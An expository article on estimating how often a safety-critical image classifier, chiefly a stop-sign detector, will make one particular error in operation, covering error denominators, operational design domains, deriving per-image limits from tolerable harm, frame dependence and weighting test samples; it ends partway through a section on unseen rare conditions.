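# Estimating how often a classifier will make a particular error in operation

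## The error, the operating domain and the probability in question

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, for instance an image to "stop sign" or "no stop sign". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose parameters a training algorithm has adjusted to fit labelled examples. All image classifiers make mistakes, and in a safety-related system the consequences of those mistakes differ greatly. Engineers often need to estimate how often a classifier will make one particular error once the system is in service. Their methods come largely from statistics and software reliability engineering. The estimate usually goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

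*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a vehicle that has to stop at every intersection with a stop sign. A camera component decides, image by image, whether a sign is there. The dangerous outcome is that the component misses a sign and doesn't flag its answer as doubtful. If it does flag doubt, the rest of the vehicle can still slow down or hand over to the driver. If it reports a sign where there is none, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, which may also be a hazard, but a separate one with its own limit. The unflagged miss is the target error, meaning the one misclassification at issue, which engineers state as a true class (stop sign) and a wrong output (no stop sign). Kläs and colleagues want its probability to stay below 0.002, or one in 500 images that contain a stop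 sign. This limit would come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

A limit on the probability of error per image differs from a limit per sign, because a vehicle takes many images as it approaches an intersection. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an aircraft system that looks for "No Entry" signs beside the taxiway. The system collects twelve successive image results and confirms a sign once enough of them are positive, so missing the sign in one image need not suppress the alert.

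### What overall accuracy leaves out

Suppose a test drive yields 100,000 images, of which 1,000 contain a stop sign. A confusion matrix sets the true classes against the outputs (the numbers are invented):

| | Stop sign reported | None reported, flagged as doubtful | None reported, no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign present | 970 | 10 | **20** | 1,000 |
| No stop sign present | 60 | 440 | 98,500 | 99,000 |

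If we ignore the flags, the component gives the right answer on 99,910 images, an accuracy of 99.91 per cent. A component that never reported a sign would still score 99 per cent, because 99 images in 100 contain no sign. Accuracy mostly measures performance on the easy, harmless majority of images, so the twenty images in bold barely affect it.

Those twenty can also produce two very different error rates. Divided by the 1,000 images that contain a sign, they give 0.02, ten times the permitted 0.002. Divided by all 100,000 images, they give 0.0002, which is a tenth of it. Anyone who holds the second figure against the limit will pass a component that fails by a factor of ten. A simple product connects the two:

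P(sign present and missed) = P(missed, given a sign) × P(sign present) = 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

The rate over all images is useful for estimating, for example, how many dangerous misses to expect in a year of driving. But it falls whenever the vehicle spends more time on roads without stop signs, even though the component has not improved. Kläs and colleagues therefore state their target only for images with a stop sign, so a test against that target needs no other images. The operational error probability is the probability that the target error occurs on a random relevant input in actual use. In this example, the relevant inputs are the images with a stop sign.

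Published figures do not always make clear which denominator was used, and some logs lack the counts needed for both. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a monitor that allows or blocks a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it blocks twice unnecessarily and twice fails to block when it should. The rate of failures to block is 0.00004 per decision. To calculate the rate among only the decisions that called for blocking, an engineer needs to know how many there were. If there were 100, the rate would be 0.02.

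Adding the two kinds of failure together can also make an assessor too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad consider a classifier that fails once after a very long run without failure. They calculate how many more correct decisions it needs before a deliberately pessimistic assessor can be as confident in its total failure rate as before. In one scenario, the number is about 10¹³ if the assessor accounts for the type of failure, and roughly a thousandth of that if the assessor knows only that something failed. The scenario is extreme and the calculation is for the worst case, so the factor of a thousand will not carry over to a stop-sign test, but it is worrying that the less detailed record led to the more optimistic claim.

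### The operating domain and how often its conditions occur

An error probability means little unless the component's operating conditions are stated. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, light and traffic, in which a system is designed to function. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, in daytime and in good weather. For the stop-sign component, Kläs and colleagues choose "public streets in Germany", a broad domain that includes night, snow and signs half hidden behind a hedge. A stop sign in France is an out-of-scope input, and tests on German streets give no direct evidence of how the component would handle it.

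The ODD specifies which conditions and inputs can occur, but not how often. Their frequencies in use make up the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a toy example to show how much a classifier's accuracy depends on this profile. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester collects 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 per cent; another collects 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Neither tester has made a mistake. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

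Restricting the count to images with a stop sign does not remove this dependence, because those images also vary. Suppose the component misses 2 per cent of signs partly covered by snow and 0.1 per cent of all others. The signs partly covered by snow form a slice, which is a part of the ODD defined by chosen conditions. If the slice supplies 5 per cent of the stop-sign images, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00195, just inside the limit. If it supplies 10 per cent in a harder winter, the rate rises to 0.0029, which exceeds the limit even though the ODD and the component are the same.

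Statistical calculations usually also assume that the test inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that they all come from one unchanging distribution and none affects another. Images from randomly chosen moments on randomly chosen journeys come close to meeting this assumption, but thirty consecutive video frames of one sign violate it. A branch that covers the sign in the first frame will probably cover it in the other twenty-nine, so the thirty frames carry little more information than one. Salako and Muhammad assume i.i.d. inputs in their main calculations but concede that the assumption is at best approximately true for a moving vehicle.

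### Why a deterministic network has an error probability

A trained network that has stopped learning is a fixed function that always returns the same answer for exactly the same image, right or wrong, so it is not obvious how probability applies to its errors. Safety standards have traditionally set numerical failure targets for hardware, which fails at random, but not for software, which fails systematically. Software developers are instead expected to find and remove faults. In civil aviation, as Pai explains, the severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous the development process must be, and the software itself is not assigned a failure probability.

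Bev Littlewood answered this objection in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), where he regards the usual contrast between random and systematic failures as misleading. Failures are called systematic because a program that has failed on some input will fail on it again until someone removes the fault. But the people who depend on the program care about when it will next fail, which depends on when an input that triggers the fault next occurs. That timing depends on the environment and nobody can predict it exactly, so even a perfectly repeatable fault produces failures at uncertain times.

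Pai writes the same idea as a sum. Let Pr(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

P(error) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x)

with the sum running over all possible inputs. The network fixes every e(x) once and for all, and all the chance sits in Pr(x). For the stop-sign component, the sum runs over images that contain a sign, weighted by their frequencies among such images, and e(x) is 1 only for a miss without a warning.

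Suppose the component fails only when a low sun is directly behind the sign, and always fails then. If such scenes account for one stop-sign image in 1,000, the operational error probability is 0.001. In a town whose main road runs from east to west, the share might be one in 200, which would give the same network an error probability of 0.005. The probability therefore depends on both the component and its surroundings. Littlewood makes the same point about operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. The low sun is a triggering condition, which is a condition of the scene or sensor that makes the target error more likely. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, similarly describes failures as the result of certain inputs exposing weaknesses in the trained model.

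Developers of conventional software can reasonably aim to remove its faults, even if they rarely remove them all. But a network has no line of code to correct, as Wiesbrock points out, and nobody knows which of its many parameters is responsible for a given mistake. The National Academies conclude that machine-learnt perception will never be perfect. This is partly because images can be ambiguous at a distance or in fog, and partly because training tends to favour common cases over less common ones. If some faults are bound to remain, it makes sense to ask how often use will activate them. A single failed test cannot answer that question. It proves that e(x) equals 1 for some input, which everyone expected, but does not show whether similar inputs turn up daily or once in a decade.

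### The measured rate, the rate in use and the confidence

If the component makes the target error ten times in a test on 10,000 images with stop signs, the measured error rate is 0.001, half the limit. This rate is certain for those 10,000 images, provided the reference labels are right.

The rate at which the classifier will make the error in use is a failure probability. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, interpret such a probability as the share of failures in an imaginary, infinitely long series of independently selected demands on the system. Nobody ever observes such a series, but the probability still has a definite value, much as a slightly bent coin has a definite probability of landing heads even if nobody has tossed it.

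The remaining question is how sure anyone can be of the error rate in operation after seeing the test results. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty in the world, such as how the coin's next toss will fall, from uncertainty about the world, such as the coin's probability of heads. More tosses reduce only the second kind. Likewise, a larger test can narrow the range of plausible values for the operational error probability, but an engineer still cannot use it to determine whether the component will miss the next sign.

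A confidence bound expresses this narrowing as a number. It is an upper limit on the error rate, computed from test results. At 95 per cent confidence, the procedure gives a limit below the true rate in at most 5 per cent of repeated tests. For ten errors in 10,000 independent images, the standard binomial calculation gives a bound of about 0.0017 at this level, which satisfies the limit of 0.002. At the 99.99 per cent confidence that Kläs and colleagues ask for, the same ten errors give a bound of about 0.0028, so the component fails, although its measured error rate is half of what the target allows. The confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is over many tests, not the probability that this particular component meets its target. Calculating that probability also requires some belief about the component before the test.

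Reports often fail to distinguish these matters. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards institute's February 2026 summary of its guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The examples are language models, but the distinction applies generally. Estimates of accuracy over the wider population have wider margins of uncertainty, because the choice of test questions is partly luck, and some pairs of models that differ significantly on the fixed set do not differ significantly in the wider population.

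The wider population still includes only items like those in the test. A bound of 0.0017 accounts for chance in which images were drawn from a source, but not for the possibility that the source differs from what the classifier will meet in operation. If the 10,000 images all date from July, the bound applies only to images from July. Burton therefore treats any measured failure rate as an approximation to the rate in operation, because nobody knows exactly how often the triggering conditions occur there. He does not expect that anyone ever will for an environment as open as road traffic.

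For this reason engineers seldom rely on a single test. They can combine a sample that represents the ODD with targeted validation focused on the triggering conditions, robustness checks, and what they already know from development and earlier operation. Evidence about run-time measures, such as monitors or a second channel that catch a miss while the vehicle is moving, helps them estimate how many of the remaining errors go undetected.

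## From tolerable harm to a target for one error

Safety engineers derive a limit such as 0.002 by working backwards. They decide how often a system may cause a certain harm, then how often the vehicle may behave in a way that can lead to that harm, and finally how often one component may make a particular error.

For road vehicles, the main guidance is ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera cannot detect a sign against a low sun. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) closely examines two terms from the standard. An acceptance criterion is the level at which a risk stops being unreasonable, such as a maximum rate of injuries. A validation target is a value that a manufacturer has to reach in testing to argue that the system meets the criterion, such as a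 number of hours driven without a dangerous event.

### How often the vehicle may run a stop sign

An acceptance criterion needs a benchmark. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list the usual rationales: the new system should be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, prevent more harm than it causes, add little to the risk of death that people already face, or carry a risk as low as is reasonably practicable. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, start from human drivers, who by their figures have a severe accident about once every 100,000 hours. They want automated vehicles to do 10 to 100 times better, which means one collision in 1 to 10 million hours. The choice of a target within that range is a policy decision, and it changes every number calculated from the target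 by up to a factor of ten.

Suppose a manufacturer accepts one severe collision in 10 million hours from running stop signs, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Most run stop signs do not end in a severe collision, so the vehicle may run them more often than that. An annex to ISO 21448 expresses this as a product:

A = R × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

A is the tolerable rate of harm and R the rate of the hazardous behaviour (HB), here driving past a stop sign without stopping. E stands for exposure, meaning that somebody is in the way. C means that nobody manages to avoid the collision, and S that the collision is severe. The engineer estimates the three probabilities and solves for R. With invented values, chosen so that the chain ends at the familiar limit:

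| Step | Assumed value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable severe collisions from running stop signs | | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Somebody is in the way | 1 in 100 | |
| Nobody avoids the collision | 1 in 20 | |
| The collision is severe | 1 in 10 | |
| Tolerable rate of running stop signs | 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.00005 | 0.002 per hour |
| The vehicle meets one stop sign every two hours | 0.002 ÷ 0.5 | 0.004 per sign |
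| The camera component gets half of the allowance | 0.004 ÷ 2 | **0.002 per sign** |

The last step uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. The vehicle may run a stop sign because the camera component misses it, because the planning software does not respond to it or because the brakes fail. Any one of these is enough, so the engineer joins them with an OR gate and adds their probabilities. The sum may be too high but never too low, even if the causes are linked. Where two things must both fail, the engineer uses an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, but the product is too low if one failure makes the other more likely.

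The preceding step, from hours to signs, separates how often the vehicle meets a stop sign from how often it fails at one. According to Betschinske and colleagues, engineers can estimate the two separately and by different methods. If each estimate holds with 95 per cent confidence, the combined result holds with at least 90 per cent confidence.

### From the criterion to a validation target

If dangerous events occur independently and at a constant average rate, a test without a single event supports a claim about that rate once it has lasted long enough. The annex gives the required length as

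τ = −ln(1 − c) / R

where c is the confidence level. At 95 per cent, the numerator is about 3. A manufacturer who tested directly for severe collisions at 10⁻⁷ per hour would have to drive 30 million hours without one. Testing for run stop signs at 0.002 per hour takes about 1,500 hours. The whole saving, a factor of 20,000, comes from the three probabilities in the table, and the shorter test is only as trustworthy as they are.

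If the vehicle runs one sign during those 1,500 hours, it fails. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the manufacturer cannot then keep driving until the average looks better, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the manufacturer has to modify the system and start a new test.

The standard's example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. In Betschinske and colleagues' reconstruction, a vehicle with the system must travel at least as far between needless stops, on average, as human drivers travel between rear-end collisions. This limit is strict because many needless stops cause no collision, but it is also lenient because it compares the system's possible harm with all rear-end collisions, including those the system could never have prevented.

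Manufacturers do not have to calculate any of this. Putze and colleagues found that the binding clauses of ISO 21448 allow a purely qualitative assessment of every risk and that the formulas appear only in annexes provided for information. They consider a qualitative assessment reasonable in the concept phase. But the assessment in ISO 21448 leaves out exposure and covers only whether a hazard is generally controllable and whether it can cause harm. They see this as a step back from the graded classification in ISO 26262, the older standard on malfunctions.

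### Where the decomposition fails

Putze and colleagues also find three mistakes in the four-factor product. Its probabilities leave out conditions they depend on. For example, the chance that a collision is severe may depend on what the vehicle did wrong and where, not only on the fact that nobody avoided the collision.

In the earlier example, the component missed 2 per cent of signs partly covered by snow, which made up 5 per cent of the images, and 0.1 per cent of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 0.00195. Suppose a miss leads to a severe collision with probability 0.00005 on a clear road but 0.0005 in snow, where other drivers cannot brake in time. Averaged over all images, that probability is 0.0000725. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ severe collisions per image. Calculating snow and clear roads separately and adding the results gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly four times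 as much, because the component misses signs more often in snow, where a miss is more likely to cause a severe collision.

The product also allows for only one hazardous behaviour, while most harms have several. Putze and colleagues use the example of ice plates on the roof of a truck. An automated vehicle may follow the truck too closely because it cannot properly observe the load, or it may swerve badly when a plate falls. Either can end with ice hitting the vehicle and injuring somebody inside, so both have to fit within one tolerable rate. They therefore replace the product with a sum over all known chains of events:

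P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. Snow and clear roads would each get their own term. The bound assumes that harm arises only through chains somebody has identified, which is a strong assumption for an open road.

Their third objection is harder to answer. The annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, as though they depended only on traffic, but an automated vehicle partly determines the situations it gets into. One that uses motorways more often will follow more trucks. If a new route planner sends the stop-sign vehicle through side streets, where it meets two stop signs an hour instead of one every two hours, the camera's limit drops from 0.002 to 0.0005 per sign, even though the camera is unchanged. The speed at which the vehicle enters a junction also affects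 whether others can avoid it. Each probability therefore needs its own evidence for the system in question, or a reason why older data still apply. Oboril and colleagues omit this step from their basic model. They multiply the perception error rate by the probability of a dangerous traffic situation and assume that the two are independent, though they recommend separate calculations for different speed ranges.

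Even a correct decomposition usually contains estimates. Betschinske and colleagues note that the factors are used without confidence levels and consider this acceptable if engineers treat the result as a refined threshold, since many benchmarks have no confidence levels either. That is reasonable for setting a target, but the target is then only approximate. If a target of 0.002 assumes that somebody is in the way at 1 junction in 100, and the true figure is 1 in 50, the target should be 0.001.

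### From one encounter to one image

The limit so far applies to a sign, but the component works on images, so the limit must be converted. Pai does this for the aircraft system that looks for "No Entry" signs. Because the pilots are the main safeguard and the system only warns them, a missing alert counts as a minor failure, which is permitted at a rate of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier analysis of the system allotted 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs, then halved this, assuming two signs per four-hour flight. Pai corrects that analysis's fault tree, which confused a missing alert with a breakdown of the alerting system, but keeps its limit that the system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

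The system confirms a sign when at least six of twelve successive images show it, so it fails when seven or more are misses. If every image has the same miss probability p, independently of the others, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. This reaches the limit of 0.0002 at a p of about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00005. The network may thus miss one image in ten, provided the misses are well scattered. The result also depends on the confirmation rule: if seven positive images were needed, p could be at most about 0.09, and if five were enough, about 0.18. A lower threshold makes false confirmations easier, and these are not yet part of the model.

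Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is harmless for setting requirements as long as engineers verify the finished component on real, dependent sequences. That verification is essential, because only a test of whole encounters would reveal the problem with a network that misses all twelve images of one sign in ten and no images of the others. Such a network would have the required miss rate of 0.1 per image, but it would fail in one taxi operation in ten, 500 times the limit.

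The same gap exists for the stop sign. Suppose the component misses 5 per cent of images, the vehicle takes five images of each sign, and one detection is enough to make it stop. If the misses are independent, the vehicle misses all five with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If they always coincide, the probability is 0.05. The two answers differ by a factor of 160,000, and an engineer cannot work out which is right from the miss rate per image.

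Real sequences lie between these extremes, since some causes of a miss last for the whole approach and others only for a moment. Suppose one sign in ten is partly hidden, and the component misses each image of a partly hidden sign with probability 0.5, independently of the other images, but never misses a clear sign. The miss rate per image is still 0.05, but the vehicle now misses all five images with probability 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.003. This probability is a sixteenth of the worst case and 10,000 times the figure for independent misses.

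Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used about 1,300 series of German traffic-sign images, each recorded as a car approached one sign. They added nine kinds of defect, such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, and let only motion blur and artificial backlight vary within a series. They assumed rather than measured that the other defects stay constant, but the assumption is plausible, because a lens that is dirty sixty metres from the sign is still dirty at twenty. They warn against multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, because this assumes that the errors are independent. They also consider taking the highest of these probabilities likely to be too cautious, which can make a system unusable.

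The length of misses can matter more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) includes simulations of a vehicle that follows another and intermittently fails to detect it. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did, and even a vehicle with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, accordingly includes a "linking expression" that uses the probabilities of errors in single frames to bound the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors. The expression can differ with conditions, so one that works in clear weather may not work in fog.

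A simple, cautious choice for the stop-sign component is to limit misses to 0.002 per image. The vehicle cannot miss a sign in all five images more often than it misses it in any particular one. If every sign supplies the same number of images and a single detection is enough, this limit therefore guarantees a miss rate of at most 0.002 per sign, however the misses cluster. Assuming that misses are independent would relax the limit to 0.29 per image, because 0.29⁵ is about 0.002, but few people would want to rely on that assumption to defend a component that misses a sign in more than a quarter of its images.

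Engineers can also lose track of the unit when they compare a result with its limit. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) derive a limit of 1 in 10,000 per landing approach for the probability that a network fails to detect the runway. They then estimate this probability at 5.8 in 1,000 and suggest switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. But they base the estimate on individual positions drawn at random from the range of distances and glide angles. The result is closer to a rate per image than a rate per approach, so comparing it with the limit requires a further step like Pai's.

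### Why each error needs its own limit

A limit derived in this way applies to only one error, because other errors cause harm in other ways. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a one-second false alarm on a motorway at 130 km/h can cause a serious rear-end collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. Failing to detect a stationary vehicle ahead can cause a collision even when no vehicle is close behind, so the same limit would hardly suit both errors.

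Confusions between signs differ just as much. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, assign each one a severity level: 0 for no safety risk, 1 for minor effects and 2 for a possible serious accident. Part of their matrix looks like this:

| True sign | Read as speed limit 60 | Read as stop | Read as danger | Read as go right |
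|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 60 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Danger | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The matrix is not symmetrical. Reading a speed limit as "go right" scores 1, while the reverse scores 0. The levels are judgements, and some are debatable. A vehicle that takes a stop sign for a general danger warning may slow down but has no reason to stop, so the 0 seems too low. The matrix also has no column for "no sign reported", so an engineer who adopted it unchanged would have nowhere to enter the missed stop sign. Gao and colleagues list a missing output as a separate failure mode and concentrate on confusions.

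Gao and colleagues then multiplied the frequency of each confusion by a score of 0, 1 or 10, according to its level, and added up the results. They used this total to weight the votes of three networks, and compared these weights with ones proposed by a language model. On 6,315 test images, the language model's weights gave higher accuracy (98.50 against 98.40 per cent), but also more errors at level 2 (13 against 11) and level 1 (42 against 24). The difference of two severe errors could easily be chance. Still, ranking the two versions by accuracy would have favoured the one with more errors at both levels.

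A total score is useful for choosing between designs, but it cannot replace separate limits, because it counts ten minor errors as much as one that may kill somebody. Suppose that reading a stop sign as a speed limit leads to a severe collision ten times as often as missing the sign, since the vehicle may accelerate into the junction. The limit for the misreading would then have to be 0.0002, compared with 0.002 for the miss. If the manufacturer counts both errors against the same tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and splits it equally between them, the limits fall to 0.001 for the miss and 0.0001 for the misreading.

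## Making a test sample represent the operating domain

Testers of conventional software often aim for coverage. They list the conditions that may affect a program, such as speed, rain and road surface, and choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values, or every triple, occurs at least once. This finds faults efficiently, because a fault that needs both rain and high speed will show up in the test that combines them. But the set contains rare combinations about as often as common ones, so the share of failed tests is a poor estimate of how often the program will fail in use.

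In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tried this kind of testing on an object detector, using COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They sorted the photographs by whether they showed people, vehicles, outdoor objects or accessories. They then compared random test sets with sets of the same size that covered all pairs, triples or quadruples of these labels. The stricter the coverage rule, the less the test set resembled the collection as a whole. They conclude that such tests can never reproduce the accuracy a developer reports.

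In the dogs-and-cats example, too, both testers covered both animals, yet one measured an accuracy of 94 per cent and the other 86. Either could have got the right figure from their existing photographs by counting the results for cats and dogs separately and combining them in the proportions expected in operation.

### Weighting the slices

If an engineer divides the ODD into slices that do not overlap and leave nothing out, the operational error probability is

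p = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of relevant inputs that slice i supplies in operation, and pᵢ is the probability of the target error within that slice. For the animals, this is 4/7 × 0.05 + 3/7 × 0.15, or 0.093, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90.7 per cent.

Wiesbrock recommends the same calculation for existing test results. Suppose a test fleet has collected 10,000 stop-sign images, mostly in summer, and 100 of them show signs partly covered by snow. The component misses the sign in 2 of these images and in 10 of the other 9,900. The raw miss rate is 0.0012, well within the limit of 0.002. But if snowy signs make up 5 per cent of the images in operation, the weighted rate is 0.05 × 2/100 + 0.95 × 10/9,900, or 0.00196, just within the limit.

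Each snow image now counts five times as much as before. One fewer miss in the snow would have made the result 0.0015, and one more would have made it 0.0025. The weighting has removed a bias but made the estimate much less certain, which is why Wiesbrock tells engineers to recalculate the significance of re-weighted results. He also requires test data for every part of the ODD that occurs with non-negligible probability. Weighting could not have corrected the bias if the fleet had photographed no signs in snow.

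The weights can be wrong. If Δwᵢ is the error in the weight of slice i, the resulting error in p is Σ Δwᵢ · pᵢ. The weights must add up to one, so giving one slice too much weight means giving too little to others. Moving a share δ from slice j to slice i changes p by δ · (pᵢ − pⱼ), so the mistake matters only to the extent that the two slices have different error rates. Confusing dawn with dusk, for example, has no effect on p if the error rate is the same at both times.

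Confusing snow with clear conditions is more serious. With miss rates of 2 per cent in snow and 0.1 per cent elsewhere, every additional percentage point of snow adds 0.00019 to p, almost a tenth of the limit. The component stays within the limit only while snowy signs make up less than about 5.3 per cent of the images. Suppose an engineer examines 1,000 randomly chosen stop-sign images from operation and finds snow in 50. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of snow runs from about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent, so p could be anywhere from 0.0017 to 0.0022, even if both miss rates are known exactly. A cautious engineer would use the upper end for the harder slice. The same formula also lets engineers over-represent hard slices in a test and correct for this afterwards.

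### Modelling how often conditions occur

A realistic ODD has far more than two slices, which makes them harder to weight. Wiesbrock handles this with a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, with their attributes and relations, and his extension assigns a probability to every combination of them. His main example is a self-driving train that has to recognise signals and obstacles.

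The modeller first lists entities and their attributes. For a railway, the list includes track sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, as well as signals, crossing roads, stations and weather. For the stop-sign component, the list might include the sign's condition, anything partly hiding the sign, the light, the weather and the distance.

The next step is to divide each attribute into a few classes, such as "short" and "long". Each combination of classes forms one part of the domain, which Wiesbrock treats as an abstract test case. Ten attributes with four classes each give more than a million combinations, and nobody can look up how often each occurs.

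The modeller therefore starts with the frequency of each attribute on its own, which takes only forty numbers in this example. Weather services publish how often it snows, and railway organisations know what share of their lines is high-speed. Sometimes a formula can replace the numbers. For example, wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, a standard family of curves, so he can calculate how often the wind exceeds whatever speed he counts as "strong".

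The modeller next describes each dependency between attributes by stating a rule and how much random variation it allows. Dependencies can be strict (it does not snow when it is warm) or loose (high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves than urban ones). An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that follows the rule as closely as possible while leaving the frequency of each single attribute unchanged.

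Dependencies can decide whether a component passes. In the following invented example, the numbers are percentages of stop-sign images:

| | Dark | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow on the sign | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| No snow on the sign | 27 | 68 | 95 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Snow and darkness occur together in 3 per cent of the images, because snow falls in the months with long nights. If the two were independent, they would do so in 1.5 per cent, given the same overall shares of snow and darkness. Suppose the component misses 4 per cent of signs in snow and darkness and 0.1 per cent of all other signs. Its overall miss rate is then 0.0022, which is too high, but an engineer who assumed independence would calculate 0.0016 and accept the component.

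Once the model is complete, a program draws combinations at random according to their probabilities and turns them into concrete test cases. For a train whose speed is "fast", meaning 50 to 150 km/h, it might pick 87 km/h. A simulator can then render the scene.

The remaining decision is how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock's criterion, which he calls the uniformity hypothesis, is to keep dividing until the test object is likely to fail equally often throughout each part. The slice of snowy signs probably does not meet this criterion. Suppose the component misses 0.5 per cent of signs with a dusting of snow and 5 per cent of signs with a thick layer. If two thirds have only a dusting, the average for the slice is the 2 per cent used earlier. In a winter when half of them have a thick layer, the average is 2.75 per cent and the overall miss rate rises to 0.0023. Weighting by "snow" alone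 would not reflect this change, because snowy signs are no more frequent than before. But every further division leaves fewer test images in each part, and Wiesbrock admits that nobody with realistic resources can carry out the refinement systematically, though he argues that even a rough model is better than none.

An experiment by Wiesbrock and Großmann gives this view some support. They used a network trained on the PETA image collection to recognise attributes of pedestrians, and selected test images from PETA in five ways. The developer's figure for accuracy was about 0.955. Test sets that gave all classes equal weight produced clearly different results. Sets that matched the frequency of each attribute came much closer, and it hardly mattered whether the frequencies came from PETA or from the experimenters' estimates. Modelling the dependencies between attributes as well improved the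 results further.

It is encouraging that the estimates worked, since they came from web statistics and the experimenters' own experience. But every test image came from PETA, and the results were compared with the developer's figure. The experiment therefore shows that a model of frequencies can reproduce the result for a given collection, not that the collection resembles any real street. It also concerned average accuracy, which is less sensitive to rare conditions than a miss rate near 0.002.

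The railway model is at an earlier stage. Wiesbrock shows that his method can describe tracks, signals, weather and a few vehicles. A research project used a rudimentary version of it to generate test scenes for an object detector. For simplicity, he makes several distributions uniform and leaves out the tendency of cars to slow down near a level crossing. He says the next step is an in-depth test on a concrete AI system.

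Even good statistics may describe the wrong population. Wiesbrock takes the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany as the ratio in photographs, but a camera on a street will photograph many dogs on leads and few cats. If it photographed four dogs for every cat, the accuracy would be 87 per cent. Likewise, the share of hours with snow is not the share of stop-sign images with snow, because people drive less in bad weather and a slow vehicle takes more images of each sign. An engineer has to judge how the system will be used and justify those judgements separately from the weather data.

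Recording real journeys avoids many of these judgements. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue that people can describe an ODD only coarsely, because the possible combinations become practically infinite at the level of pixels. They would use the description to plan where and when to record, and rely on the recordings for the details it leaves out. If the journeys are a random sample of actual use, the conditions appear in the right proportions, so nobody has to estimate weights. The proportions still go out of date. When electric scooters appeared on the roads, for example, many existing data sets contained none.

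### Conditions the sample never contained

A few common conditions account for most images of road traffic, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a share too large to ignore. A stop sign may have a garland around it, a mattress leaning against it or half its paint missing. Suppose there are 300 such conditions, each occurring in one stop-sign image in 100,000. Together they account for 0.003 of stop-sign images, which is more than the permitted miss rate. A random sample of 10,000 stop-sign images will contain about 30 that show one of these conditions, and will leave out about 270 of the conditions.

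An engineer can estimate the share of operation that belongs to these missing conditions without knowing what they are. The method goes back to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing which, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, grew out of their attempts to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The engineer counts the conditions that appear exactly once in the sample, f₁, and divides by the sample size n:

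estimated unseen share = f₁ / n

This works because an image whose condition appears only once in the sample would have shown a new condition to someone who had seen all the other images. The fraction of such images is f₁/n, and the next image from operation should show a new condition about equally often.

In the example, about 27 of the 300 rare conditions will appear exactly once, so the estimate is 27/10,000, or 0.0027. The true combined probability of the conditions that do not appear at all is also about 0.0027.

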